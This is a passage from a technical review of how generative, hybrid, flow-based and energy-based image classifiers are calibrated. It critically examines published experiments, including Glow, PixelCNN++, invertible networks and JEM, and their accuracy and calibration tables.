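Deep generative models don't assume that pixels are independent, but they have to describe far more than the label, so even small relative errors can outweigh the evidence about the class. Researchers score these models in bits per dimension, the average number of bits that an ideal compression program based on the model would need for each number in the image. *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018), a normalizing flow, reached 3.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, or about 10,300 bits for the 3,072 numbers in an image. A label among ten classes carries at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, about 0.03% of that. The label's share remains tiny with better density models. *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports 2.43 bits per dimension, or about 7,500 bits per image.

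Errors in the estimated density of an input cancel in Bayes' rule only if they are the same for every class. Suppose a model underestimates the density of a photograph by 0.01 bits per dimension more under "dog" than under "cat". Over the whole image this adds up to about 31 bits, which multiplies the odds in favour of "cat" by about 1.8 billion.

Errors in the model of the inputs cause overconfidence even if they favour no class. Suppose that some images are equally likely to belong to either of two classes, and that the error in the log-odds is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 20 nats. That is less than 0.3% of the 7,100 nats that Glow uses to encode a typical image. The classifier would be more than 99% confident on 82% of these images, but right on only half of those confident predictions.

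Biologists have seen this effect when choosing between evolutionary trees. *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution* describes how a Bayesian analysis of very large datasets can assign increasing probability to a wrong tree. This happens when the candidate trees are nearly equally wrong, because confidence then grows faster than accuracy. A generative classifier similarly chooses between class densities for each image, using the pixels as data. Confidence can saturate in the same way in classifiers built from diffusion models.

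### What maximum likelihood rewards

Training could in principle remove the errors that matter for the label, but *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) explains why the joint loss does little to encourage this. The loss is the sum of an image term, −log p(x), and a label term, −log p(y | x). With C classes, a model that gives every class the same probability has a label term of log C. For ten classes that is 2.3 nats, while the image term is in the thousands. A slightly better model of background texture can therefore lower the loss by as much as replacing those uniform label predictions with perfect ones.

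A confident mistake can add an arbitrarily large amount to the loss. A model that can't separate the classes well may therefore reach its lowest loss by making their densities nearly identical, which gives poor accuracy but modest confidence. So the label's small share of the loss doesn't by itself imply overconfidence.

Fetaya and colleagues trained a version of the flow model Glow on CIFAR-10, with a separate normal distribution for each class in its internal representation. They also trained PixelCNN++, a network that predicts each pixel from the earlier ones. In a second, reweighted flow, they divided the image term by 3,072, which amounts to a generative weight λ of about 1/3,000. A third flow kept the class information in a small part of the representation and gave that part extra weight.

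| Model and training | Accuracy | Bits per dimension (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, likelihood only | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Flow, extra weight on the label | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Flow, label in a separate part | 84.0% | 3.53 |
| PixelCNN++, likelihood only | 25.5% | 3.05 |
| PixelCNN++, extra weight on the label | 85.8% | 3.34 |

The best density model in the table is the worst classifier. Putting extra weight on the label raised the accuracy of PixelCNN++ by 60 percentage points but lowered its log-likelihood by about 890 bits per image, far more than the 3.3 bits of information a label can carry. On MNIST, where the digits have plain backgrounds, the flow reached 96.9% accuracy without extra weight. These experiments show that a model can have a good likelihood and still model the label poorly. They don't show whether such a model is overconfident, because Fetaya and colleagues did not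 measure calibration.

A nearly perfect likelihood guarantees good label probabilities on average. The model's expected loss minus that of the true distribution, called the *KL divergence*, splits into an image part and a label part just as the loss does, and neither part can be negative. If the total is below 0.01 nats, so is the label part. But for a CIFAR-10 image, 0.01 nats is about 0.000005 bits per dimension, and the later result of 2.43 bits per dimension suggests that Glow's loss was at least 0.9 bits per dimension above the true distribution's.

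Even this guarantee covers only inputs from the training distribution. Fetaya and colleagues proved that a nearly perfect joint model can still be confidently wrong right next to ordinary inputs. In their example, class 0 lies almost entirely in a thin shell around a ball of radius 1, and class 1 in a more distant shell. Both classes also have a little probability inside the ball, class 0 much more than class 1. The model is perfect for class 1, but it spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the thin shell. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so the model of class 0 is almost right, except that it puts almost none of class 0 inside the ball.

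For example, take 200 dimensions and a shell of thickness 0.1. Suppose 0.1% of class 0 and 0.001% of class 1 lie inside the ball. An input there belongs to class 0 with probability 99%, but the model assigns class 1 a probability of 99.95%. The KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats, because just one input in 2,000 falls inside the ball, and the model's calibration on familiar data is almost perfect. Yet nearly half of all inputs lie within 0.1 of the ball, and moving one of them inside raises its density under the model, so checking for low density would not detect the altered inputs.

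This construction rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that trained models fail this way. Fetaya and colleagues tested whether they do by blending pairs of images from different classes. For all 1,179 CIFAR-10 pairs, every blend had a density above a threshold that rejected 21% of test images. On MNIST, only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs stayed above the threshold for every blend. An attack that searches between images of different classes always fooled both the classifier and its density check on CIFAR-10, but never fooled both on MNIST.

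To find the cause, they placed MNIST digits on backgrounds from CIFAR-10. The digits remained easy to classify, with 98% accuracy, but the images were much harder to model, at 4.58 bits per dimension. Blends again received high densities. The problem therefore comes largely from image content unrelated to the class.

A wrong label is also hard to spot from the density. By their formula, a gap of 13.8 nats between the class log-densities is enough for 99.999% confidence among ten classes. That gap is about 0.2% of an image's total log-density, much less than the normal variation between images.

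### When the discriminative classifier has the wrong form

Discriminative classifiers can be misspecified too. Lakkapragada (2026), in *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis*, compares them with a generative classifier that assumes the correct kind of distribution. The method covers densities of the form

p(x | y) = h(x) exp( η_y · T(x) − A(η_y) )

Here T(x) is a fixed summary of the input, h(x) is a factor common to all classes, η_y is the parameter for class y, and A makes the density integrate to one. This *exponential family* includes the normal, exponential, gamma and Poisson distributions. If both classes follow the same formula, h(x) cancels in Bayes' rule and the log-odds are linear in T(x). Training sets each η_y so that the model's average of T(x) for class y matches the average in that class.

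Lakkapragada drew artificial data from four distributions and gave the method the correct one each time. The comparison included logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), and quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA), which allows each class its own variance. Each classifier was trained on 1,000 examples and tested on 2,000 new ones. The table gives the average ECE over 100 repetitions.

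| True distribution | Matched model | LDA | QDA | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, shape 3 | 1.71% | 4.45% | 1.94% | 4.09% |
| Gamma | 2.52% | 3.64% | 7.67% | 2.65% |
| Exponential | 2.43% | 5.76% | 12.20% | 2.49% |
| Poisson | 2.07% | 3.12% | 3.43% | 2.23% |

Accuracy hardly differed. On the exponential data it was 69.2% for the matched model and logistic regression, 68.9% for LDA and 67.7% for QDA. The matched model's true calibration error is probably close to zero, since even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets an ECE of around 2% by chance with 2,000 test cases in ten bins.

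The exponential case shows that a wrong density can make confidence too high or too low. Class means of 1 and 3 with equal class frequencies reproduce the reported accuracies. At x = 6, the true probability of the class with the larger mean is 0.95. QDA gives 0.99998 because it fits the other class with a normal distribution of mean 1 and variance 1, which makes a value of 6 almost impossible, whereas the exponential distribution has a much longer tail. LDA gives only 0.83 because it replaces both variances with their average, 5, which makes the slope of the log-odds too shallow.

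Lakkapragada claims that the matched model's advantage over all three alternatives is "structural" and persists however much data there is. The results support this for LDA and QDA, since both fit normal distributions, which can't match exponential data at any sample size. For logistic regression, the claim is mostly wrong. With exponential, gamma and Poisson data, T(x) is x, so the true log-odds are linear in x, which is the form logistic regression fits. Logistic regression's ECE is within 0.2 percentage points of the matched model's in all three cases.

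Only the Weibull data show a clear gap, and Lakkapragada used only these to test whether the gap persists in larger samples. With shape 3, T(x) is x³. In the paper's test of the estimated log-odds, the two classes had scales of 2 and 4, and 70% of the examples came from the class with the smaller scale. The true log-odds of that class are

2.93 − 0.109 x³

The log-odds fall by only 0.9 between x = 0 and x = 2, then by 6.1 between x = 2 and x = 4, so no straight line in x can match them. A line that fits the middle is overconfident at very small x and underconfident at very large x.

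The paper doesn't mention giving logistic regression x³ as a feature, and the results indicate that the regression used only x. Its mean squared error in the log-odds levelled off at 0.30 between 10,000 and 100,000 examples, while the matched model's error kept falling towards zero. (The text gives a value near 10, which contradicts the paper's table.) With x³ as its input, logistic regression would have the correct form, and its estimates would also approach the true log-odds with more data. The paper's theorems, which AI systems proved in the proof language Lean, establish that a misspecified model keeps its error, but they don't establish whether logistic regression is misspecified, because that depends on its features.

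The experiment is therefore best read as measuring how much it helps to know the correct distribution. This knowledge is rare in practice, though a flexible generative model can sometimes do without it. *Generative Bayesian Filtering for State Estimation* (2026) includes a one-dimensional test on data from two normal distributions. A generative classifier built on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns densities through hidden variables, came close to the true probabilities, while an ordinary discriminative network was overconfident on inputs outside the training distribution. However, a one-dimensional density is far easier to learn than a 3,072-dimensional one.

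A model of the correct form also isn't guaranteed to be calibrated when it is fitted to a finite sample. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) reports a 2021 proof that logistic regression is overconfident even if the data follow its model and the examples far outnumber the parameters.

Apart from such sampling error, miscalibration depends on which conditional distribution the model family can represent. A generative classifier needs a family that contains the true p(x | y), while a discriminative classifier needs one that contains the true p(y | x). When the family doesn't contain the required distribution, the kind of mismatch determines whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident. Naive Bayes is overconfident because it ignores the dependence between copied features, and LDA is underconfident at x = 6 because its shared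 variance is too large.

The generative requirement is stricter because the class densities contain much more information than their ratios. For a CIFAR-10 image, a generative classifier must get the differences between its class log-densities right to within about one nat out of 7,000, while a discriminative classifier can learn those differences without modelling the rest of the image.

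## How do latent-variable and invertible networks combine a classifier with a density?

A network can contain both an accurate classifier and a density of its inputs if training gives the label more weight than the joint likelihood does. Researchers built the first deep models of this kind between 2014 and 2020. The models' error rates are now mainly of historical interest, but their designs still matter for confidence. In some, the classifier is a separate network that the density influences only during training, while in others the same parameters determine both the density and the label probabilities.

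### Autoencoders with a label

*Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (Kingma, Rezende and colleagues, 2014) extended the variational autoencoder to image sets in which only a few images have labels. The model assumes that a class y is drawn according to the class frequencies and a list of hidden numbers z is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The image x is then drawn from p(x | y, z), a distribution that a neural network computes from y and z. With handwritten digits, y is the digit and z comes to describe the handwriting, such as how far it slants.

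The likelihood of a labelled image is an average of p(x | y, z) over every possible z, which nobody can compute exactly. A second network, q(z | x, y), therefore guesses which z produced the image, and training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

log p(x, y) ≥ E[ log p(x | y, z) + log p(y) + log p(z) − log q(z | x, y) ]

The average E runs over values of z drawn from q. Call the right-hand side B(x, y). For an image without a label, a third network, q(y | x), guesses the class as well, and the bound becomes

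log p(x) ≥ Σ q(y | x) B(x, y) + H(q(y | x))

where the sum runs over the classes and H is the entropy, which is largest when q spreads its probability evenly. The q(y | x) that maximises this bound is proportional to exp B(x, y). That is Bayes' rule with the bounds in place of the exact log-densities. If B is 5 nats higher for "3" than for "8", training pushes q(y | x) towards 99.3% for "3", and it does so even if the 5 nats are an error in the model of the image.

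The network q(y | x) is also the classifier used on new images, but it doesn't appear in the bound for labelled images, so without a change it would learn only from unlabelled ones. Kingma and colleagues therefore added a classification term, α log q(y | x), for every labelled image. They first argued that every part of the model should learn from all the data, then showed that the term also follows from the variational approach if the class frequencies are uncertain. *Auxiliary Deep Generative Models* (2016), which adds more hidden variables, uses the same term to improve accuracy.

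With 100 labelled MNIST digits and the rest of the training set unlabelled, the model had an error rate of 11.97%, compared with 22.98% for a convolutional network, then the usual image classifier. Running it on features from a first autoencoder instead of on pixels reduced the error to 3.33%. With 3,000 labels, the pixel version had a higher error rate (3.92%) than the convolutional network (3.35%), while the version using autoencoder features had the lowest (2.18%). This fits the older theory that modelling the inputs helps most when labels are scarce. However, each unlabelled image needs one evaluation of B for every class, which takes a lot of computation with a thousand classes.

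Kingma and colleagues measured their classifier's errors but not its calibration. The classifier's confidence is the output of an ordinary softmax network, and the density affects it only through training.

A different link between the two parts came in 2017 from Kuleshov and Ermon, in *Deep Hybrid Models*. Where Lasserre and colleagues had tied the parameters of a classifier to those of a density, Kuleshov and Ermon let both parts use the same hidden variables. The joint model is p(y | x, z) p(x, z), and training maximises

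E[ γ log p(y | x, z) + log p(x, z) − log q(z | x) ]

At γ = 1 this is the usual lower bound on log p(x, y). Dividing it by γ gives a hybrid objective with generative weight λ = 1/γ. The classifier and the density model can each be any network. One version replaces the autoencoder with a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. This version generates images but doesn't give a density, so it can't flag unusual inputs.

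Kuleshov and Ermon reported better accuracy than earlier methods on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, when only some images had labels. However, their classifier receives the image as well as z, so it could learn to ignore z. The model would then consist of a discriminative classifier and an unrelated density, as in Minka's construction.

Gordon (2017), in *Bayesian Deep Generative Models for Semi-Supervised and Active Learning*, objected that users of these autoencoders discarded the generative model after training and classified with q(y | x), which was meant only for approximate inference. Gordon made the classifier part of the model and placed a distribution over its weights, so that predictions could average over many plausible classifiers. The method predicts a label by alternating between drawing a label and drawing the hidden variables.

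Gordon and Hernández-Lobato (2020) developed this design further in *Combining deep generative and discriminative models for Bayesian semi-supervised learning*. They found that on several tasks with few labels, the blend predicted better and was better calibrated than purely generative models. Those models are a weak baseline for calibration because misspecified class densities can be very overconfident, and the comparison doesn't show that the blend is better calibrated than a discriminative classifier.

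### A linear classifier on top of a flow

An autoencoder gives only a lower bound on the density. Nalisnick and colleagues used a normalizing flow to get the exact value. A flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a list z of equally many numbers. If z follows a simple distribution p_z, such as a standard normal, the change-of-variables formula gives the density of the image:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log | det ∂f/∂x |

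The last term is the logarithm of the determinant of the matrix of derivatives, which measures how much f stretches the space around x. For example, if x is a single number and f(x) = 2x, then x = 0.5 gives z = 1, where the standard normal density is 0.242. The function stretches the line by a factor of 2, so the density at x = 0.5 is 2 × 0.242 = 0.484.

The determinant of a large matrix is usually expensive to compute. Flows avoid this with coupling layers, which split their input into two halves, u₁ and u₂, and change only the second:

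v₁ = u₁,  v₂ = s(u₁) × u₂ + t(u₁)

Here s and t are the outputs of an ordinary network. To invert the layer, one recomputes s and t from v₁, subtracts t from v₂ and divides by s. The logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scale factors in s. The next layer uses a different split, so every number eventually changes.

Nalisnick and colleagues put a linear classifier with a softmax on top of z. They call the result a deep invertible generalised linear model. In statistics, a generalised linear model passes the output of a linear function through a fixed curve. One pass through the flow gives both p(x) and p(y | x), and training maximises log p(y | x) + λ log p(x). In the table, D is the number of values in an image, which is 784 for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for an SVHN photograph.

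| Dataset | Generative weight λ | Error | NLL | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 0.67% | 0.082 | 81.80 |
| MNIST | 0.01/D | 0.73% | 0.035 | 1.83 |
| MNIST | 1/D | 2.22% | 0.081 | 1.26 |
| MNIST | 10/D | 4.01% | 0.145 | 1.25 |
| SVHN | 0 | 4.26% | 0.225 | 15.40 |
| SVHN | 0.1/D | 4.86% | 0.260 | 3.35 |
| SVHN | 1/D | 5.23% | 0.253 | 2.40 |
| SVHN | 10/D | 7.27% | 0.268 | 2.23 |

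On MNIST, the best hybrid makes slightly more mistakes than the discriminative version but has less than half its NLL, so its probabilities must be better. This is partly because the discriminative version was poorly calibrated. A classifier with the same 0.67% error rate would have an NLL of 0.055 if it gave every prediction 99.33% confidence and spread the rest evenly over the other nine digits. The discriminative version's NLL is 0.082, probably because it gave almost full confidence to its few mistakes. Temperature scaling might have removed much of the difference, but the comparison doesn't include it.

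On SVHN, the discriminative version has the lowest error and the lowest NLL, at 0.225. The hybrids' NLL is 12 to 19% higher. The same calculation gives 0.270 for a constant confidence, so the discriminative version was already clearly better than the constant. The density therefore improved confidence on familiar data for an easy dataset where the baseline was poor, but not for SVHN, which is harder. The tables don't give ECE, so we can't tell from them how much of either difference is due to calibration.

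A third experiment predicted flight delays, training on 5 million flights and testing on 100,000 later ones. The hybrid's NLL was 5.07, compared with the best published value of 6.91, although its typical error was slightly larger. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the improvement to the density, because the later flights had lower densities on average and the model could detect the change. But the 6.91 came from a different kind of model, not from their own with λ = 0, so the improvement could also come from the way their network predicts a separate variance for each flight.

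The flow can also learn from unlabelled images by maximising log p(x) on them. With 1,000 labelled digits, the error was 6.61% and the NLL was 0.276. Adding the unlabelled digits reduced these to 0.99% and 0.069. This version also used two other techniques for unlabelled data, one that pushes the classifier towards confident predictions and one that keeps its predictions stable under small changes to the image, so the density is only one possible source of the improvement.

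### The reject rule

The hybrid's second way to represent uncertainty is a reject rule, which replaces p(y | x) with p(y) when an input's density is too low. Nalisnick and colleagues set the threshold at the lowest density of any training image and took p(y) from the class frequencies in the training set. They tested the rule on NotMNIST, a set of images of letters, for which no digit is the right answer. The discriminative network had an NLL of 29.27 on these letters, so it was extremely confident in its answers. The hybrids had NLLs between 2.30 and 2.36. Equal probabilities for all ten classes would give an NLL of 2.30, so the rule must have rejected nearly every letter.

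The rule worked less well for the SVHN model on CIFAR-10 photographs. The NLL was 4.60 for the discriminative version, and 5.06, 4.23 and 2.69 for the joint versions as λ rose from 0.1/D to 10/D. Only the largest λ brought the NLL close to 2.30, and that model made 71% more mistakes on house numbers than the discriminative one. For photographs that the rule accepted, the system still used the classifier's confidence.

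These scores measure how well the density separates the two datasets, and they would be much the same even if p(y | x) were badly calibrated. Nalisnick and colleagues also warn that flows can give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones, in which case the rule fails.

### Why the generative weight is so small

All the positive weights in the table are far below 1, mainly because the image term would otherwise be much larger than the label term. For the MNIST hybrid with λ = 1/D, the unweighted image term is about 685 nats. Dividing by D gives 0.87 nats per pixel, which is similar in size to the label term.

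Nalisnick and colleagues give a second reason. The determinant in the change-of-variables formula raises the likelihood when the flow stretches the space around the training images. Where the stretch is large, a small change in the image causes a large change in z and can change the classifier's output. Many older training methods penalize large derivatives of this kind to make a network more robust, whereas the full joint likelihood increases with them. Reducing λ weakens this effect.

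With λ below 1, the objective is no longer the log-likelihood of the data, but the model remains a proper joint distribution because, for any parameters, p(y | x) sums to one over the classes and p(x) integrates to one over the images. Kuleshov and Ermon make the same point about weighted objectives in general, which fit a single joint model by an unusual criterion. One can still draw images from the model, compute densities or apply the reject rule, all without using λ.

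Giving log p(x) a small weight λ is like assuming that many people labelled each image and all agreed, when the data contain only one label per image. If 784 people had given each MNIST digit the same label, the log-likelihood would be 784 log p(y | x) + log p(x) per image, which is 784 times the hybrid objective with λ = 1/784. That assumption is reasonable for clear digits, but it overstates the certainty for ambiguous ones, and a single label can't show which digits are ambiguous.

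If the model family contains the true distribution, every positive λ gives the same result with unlimited data, because the expected objective is highest when p(y | x) and p(x) are both correct, whatever their weights. No flow models real images exactly, so in practice λ determines how training trades errors in p(y | x) against errors in p(x). On MNIST, going from the largest weight to the smallest worsened the density from 1.25 to 1.83 bits per dimension but reduced the classification error from 4.01% to 0.73%.

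### Classes inside the flow

In the model of Nalisnick and colleagues, the weights of the linear classifier don't appear in the density. Training could multiply them all by ten, which would make the predictions far more confident without changing p(x). Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, removed this freedom. They gave each class its own normal distribution in z, with a learned centre μ_y and a variance of 1 in every direction. This makes the flow a generative classifier. The determinant is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule, leaving

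log p(y | x) = −½ ‖z − μ_y‖² + log p(y) + constant

The squared length of z is also the same for every class, so the classifier is again linear in z, but its weights are now the class centres. With two equally frequent classes whose centres are 2 apart, the classifier reproduces the earlier two-class example, where the confidences reflect the overlap between the classes.

To become more confident, the network has to move the centres further apart. This makes the density worse unless the images really do form clusters that far apart. So p(x) directly restrains p(y | x), provided that the density term has enough weight and the clusters are roughly normal.

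The training objective comes from the *information bottleneck*, a principle for learning representations. It asks for a z that contains as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the image:

minimise I(X, Z) − β I(Y, Z)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable carries about another. An invertible network loses no information, so I(X, Z) would be infinite. Ardizzone and colleagues therefore add noise to each image, much smaller than the step between neighbouring brightness levels. When they let the noise shrink and drop the terms that don't depend on the model, they are left maximising log p(x) + β log p(y | x). This is the hybrid objective again, with λ = 1/β.

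At β = 1 the objective is the ordinary joint likelihood, which gave Fetaya and colleagues such inaccurate classifiers. Ardizzone and colleagues explain this failure geometrically. Maximizing the likelihood of an image under its own class pulls the image towards the centre of that class, but doesn't push it away from the other centres. The centres then tend to collapse together, so the flow models all the images as one group. A larger β also pushes each image away from the wrong centres.

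They compared several versions on CIFAR-10, including a ResNet (a standard image classifier) with the same number of parameters. Besides ECE, the table gives the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, and the average gap weighted by bin width instead of by the number of predictions in each bin.

| Model | Error | ECE | Largest gap | Average gap by bin width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
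| Flow, joint likelihood (λ = 1) | 61.75% | 4.17% | 30.58% | 15.70% |
| Flow, λ = 1/D | 10.27% | 0.54% | 3.25% | 1.13% |
| Flow, label term only (λ = 0) | 8.72% | 0.81% | 13.94% | 5.57% |
| Invertible network with an ordinary softmax | 9.22% | 0.79% | 16.68% | 5.54% |
| ResNet | 6.51% | 0.76% | 29.29% | 10.92% |

Differences of about a quarter of a percentage point in the ECE column are hard to interpret because of how Ardizzone and colleagues calculate ECE. They bin the probabilities of all ten classes, not just that of the predicted class, and most of these are close to zero, where there is little room for error. They also use the midpoint of each bin as the stated confidence, so even a perfectly calibrated model wouldn't score zero.

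The other two columns show a much larger difference. They give weight to medium confidences, where a good classifier makes few predictions and the flow with λ = 1/D is far closer to the true frequencies than the ResNet. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the density, because the invertible networks already have smaller gaps without any density term. Raising λ from 0 to 1/D in the same flow reduces the largest gap from 13.94% to 3.25% and lowers accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points. The ResNet is nearly 4 points more accurate than the flow with λ = 1/D, and the tables don't include NLL or the Brier score, which would show whether the better calibration makes up for the lower accuracy.

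Ardizzone and colleagues did not expect the flow with λ = 1 to be the worst calibrated, and suggest that its predictions are too noisy for any benefit to show. Misspecified class densities would explain the result equally well, because they can cause overconfidence on their own.

On CIFAR-100, with ten times as many classes, the most favourable setting was λ = 10/D. The largest gap was 7.04%, compared with 20.57% for the ResNet, and ECE was again almost the same, at 0.58% and 0.65%. But the flow's error rose to 42.57%, compared with 33.78% at λ = 0 and 29.27% for the ResNet. The density term reduced accuracy much more than it did on CIFAR-10.

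### The step to ImageNet

Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, scaled the same method to ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 values at the size they used. They modelled the flow on ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, replacing each of its blocks with a coupling block. The flow needs about twice as much computation per image as ResNet-50 and has three times as many parameters (77.5 million against 25.6 million), partly because each of the 1,000 class centres is a point in 150,528 dimensions.

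They report an *overconfidence error*, which is the actual error rate of predictions made with at least 99.7% confidence, divided by 0.3%, the highest error rate consistent with that confidence. A calibrated classifier scores at most 1, apart from random variation. The generative weights in the table are the inverse of their β, with the image term averaged over its D values.

| Model | Accuracy | Overconfidence error | Bits per dimension |
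|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, λ = 1/D | 67.30% | 3.87 | 4.34 |
| Flow, λ = 1/(2D) | 71.73% | 4.13 | 6.14 |
| Flow, λ = 1/(8D) | 74.59% | 4.73 | 12.35 |
| Flow, λ = 1/(32D) | 76.18% | 4.94 | 22.68 |
| Flow, λ = 0 | 76.27% | 5.12 | 47.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.40% | 6.75 | not a density model |

All the classifiers are overconfident. Of the predictions that the ResNet makes with at least 99.7% confidence, about 2.0% are wrong, compared with 1.2% for the flow with the largest generative weight. But that flow is 10 percentage points less accurate overall. More than half of the reduction also appears at λ = 0, where training ignores the density, so that part must come from the network's design or its training. One possible cause is label smoothing, which Mackowiak and colleagues added to the standard ResNet training. It lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to about 95%, which by itself discourages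 extreme confidence.

The remaining reduction, from 5.12 to 3.87, is associated with the density term, although the trend isn't perfectly steady. A flow with λ = 1/(16D) scored 4.15, lower than the flows with the next smaller and next larger values of λ. The measure also covers only the most confident predictions and doesn't show how many of them each model makes.

Mackowiak and colleagues suggest that the better calibration may come from the class centres. Similar classes have centres close together in z, so the model is less certain which of them an input belongs to. For tabby cats and tiger cats, the distance between the centres alone implies an uncertainty of about 20%. This limits the model's confidence as in the two-class example, although here the density term has a very small weight.

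### What invertibility costs

Exact densities put strict limits on the design of these networks. Every layer must preserve all the information in the image, including background detail that is useless for the label, and z must have as many dimensions as the image. This rules out common operations such as max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. A flow also can't reuse an ordinary pretrained classifier unchanged, because most are designed to discard information.

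Later work has used flow classifiers for other purposes or on smaller problems. *ECINN* (2021) uses one to generate counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change to be classified differently. It describes the same trade-off between accurate classification and realistic images. The flows that Argouarc'h and colleagues tested in 2024 classified only small, simple images. Discriminative networks had meanwhile become much more accurate than the ResNet-50. The vision transformer that Chidambaram and Ge used in 2024 was about 9 percentage points more accurate on its ImageNet photographs than the best ImageNet flow.

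## Does training a classifier as an energy-based model calibrate it?

Flows give exact densities, but every layer has to be invertible. Energy-based models drop this requirement. An *energy-based model* gives each input x a single number E(x), its energy, and defines the density as

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs. A low energy means a high density. Any network that outputs one number can serve as E, so the density can come from a standard classifier. The price is that nobody can compute Z for images. One can compare the densities of two images, but not calculate either of them.

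### A density in the logits

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that an ordinary classifier leaves part of its output unused. Write f_y(x) for the logit of class y. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all of them changes no class probability. The *joint energy-based model*, or JEM, gives this spare freedom a meaning. It treats each logit as log p(x, y) up to a constant:

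p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Summing over the classes gives the density of the input:

p(x) = Σ_y exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Log p(x) is the log-sum-exp of the logits minus log Z. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives the usual softmax for p(y | x).

Suppose one image has the logits 2 and 0 and another has 12 and 10. The model gives the first class a probability of 88% for both images. Their log-sum-exps are 2.13 and 12.13, so the model gives the second image a density e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as high as the first.

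Reading the logits this way doesn't change a classifier's confidence. It also doesn't tie confidence to density, because the logits f_y(x) = log p(y | x) + log p(x) can reproduce any p(y | x) together with any p(x). A flexible enough network could learn the density perfectly and stay badly overconfident, as in Minka's construction with separate parameters. If training on log p(x) improves calibration, it must do so through the weights that p(y | x) and p(x) share.

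The two-class example with means −1 and +1 shows how using the same logits for the classifier and the density could help calibration. At x = 0.5 the correct confidence is 73%. Multiplying both logits by ten would raise it to 99.995%, but it would also turn the density into two narrow peaks, each with a variance of 0.1. At x = 2, one standard deviation from the centre of the positive class, the density would drop from 0.123 to 0.004. The log p(x) term therefore penalizes inflated logits. The flow of Nalisnick and colleagues had no such penalty, because its classifier weights did not appear in the density. A network could still avoid the penalty by adding the same function of x to both logits, which would correct the density without reducing the overconfidence. Experiments are needed to show whether trained networks do this.

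### One training step

JEM maximises log p(y | x) + log p(x). The first term is the usual cross-entropy objective. The gradient of the second with respect to the weights θ is

∂ log p(x)/∂θ = E[ ∂E(x′)/∂θ ] − ∂E(x)/∂θ

where the average runs over images x′ drawn from the model's own density. Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images that are likely under the model.

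Drawing x′ is the hard part. Grathwohl and colleagues use *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, which repeatedly moves an image towards lower energy and adds some noise:

x_{i+1} = x_i − (η/2) ∂E(x_i)/∂x_i + noise

One training step then runs as follows:

1. Compute the cross-entropy on a batch of labelled images.
2. Take starting images from a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples, or, with a probability of 5%, start from random noise.
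3. Apply 20 Langevin steps to each.
4. Subtract the average log-sum-exp of these samples from that of the real images, and add the difference to the objective.
5. Update the weights and put the samples back in the buffer.

Because of the buffer, a sample goes through about 20 rounds, or 400 Langevin steps, before noise replaces it.

These samples are not faithful draws from p(x). In theory the variance of the noise should equal η. Grathwohl and colleagues set η to 2, so the standard deviation should have been 1.41, but they used 0.01, about 140 times less. The procedure is therefore closer to climbing towards peaks of the density than to sampling from it. They also found that on CIFAR-10, young samples almost always looked like frogs and old ones like cars, although the dataset contains equally many of each. So although the generative weight λ is nominally 1, the network isn't trained on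 the full joint likelihood, which made Fetaya and colleagues' classifiers so inaccurate.

The choice of factorisation strongly affects accuracy. Earlier energy-based classifiers had maximised log p(x | y) + log p(y). When Grathwohl and colleagues trained JEM that way, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.9% to 30.1%. They explain that each class density then has its own unknown constant Z_y, and Bayes' rule needs the ratios between these constants. If log Z_y differs by 5 between two classes and the classifier ignores this, its odds are wrong by a factor of 148. The labels also then affect the weights only through gradients estimated with a rough sampler, whereas the cross-entropy term has an exact gradient.

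### Calibration on familiar images

For their main calibration experiment, Grathwohl and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-100. They first removed its batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using each batch's statistics. With ordinary training, the network reached 74.2% accuracy and was highly overconfident. When trained as a JEM, it reached 72.2% accuracy and had a much lower ECE.

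*JEM++* (Yang and Ji, 2021) reports an ECE for JEM of 4.87% on CIFAR-100 and 4.2% on CIFAR-10. For *Non-Generative Energy Based Models* (2023), Piland, Sweet and colleagues used a modified version of the original code to train five networks with cross-entropy and five with JEM. On CIFAR-100, the average ECE was 22.7% with cross-entropy and 8.1% with JEM, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points for JEM. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 5.0% and 4.1%, a difference smaller than JEM's standard error of 1.1 points.

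The gain on CIFAR-100 is real and large. If the cross-entropy networks were about as accurate as the original baseline, at 74%, their average confidence was around 97%. A low ECE proves little by itself, but *JUCAL* adds that a very high one does indicate inaccurate uncertainty. JEM removed most of the calibration error but lowered accuracy by two points. These experiments measured calibration only by ECE, so they don't show how much the probabilities improved under a proper scoring rule.

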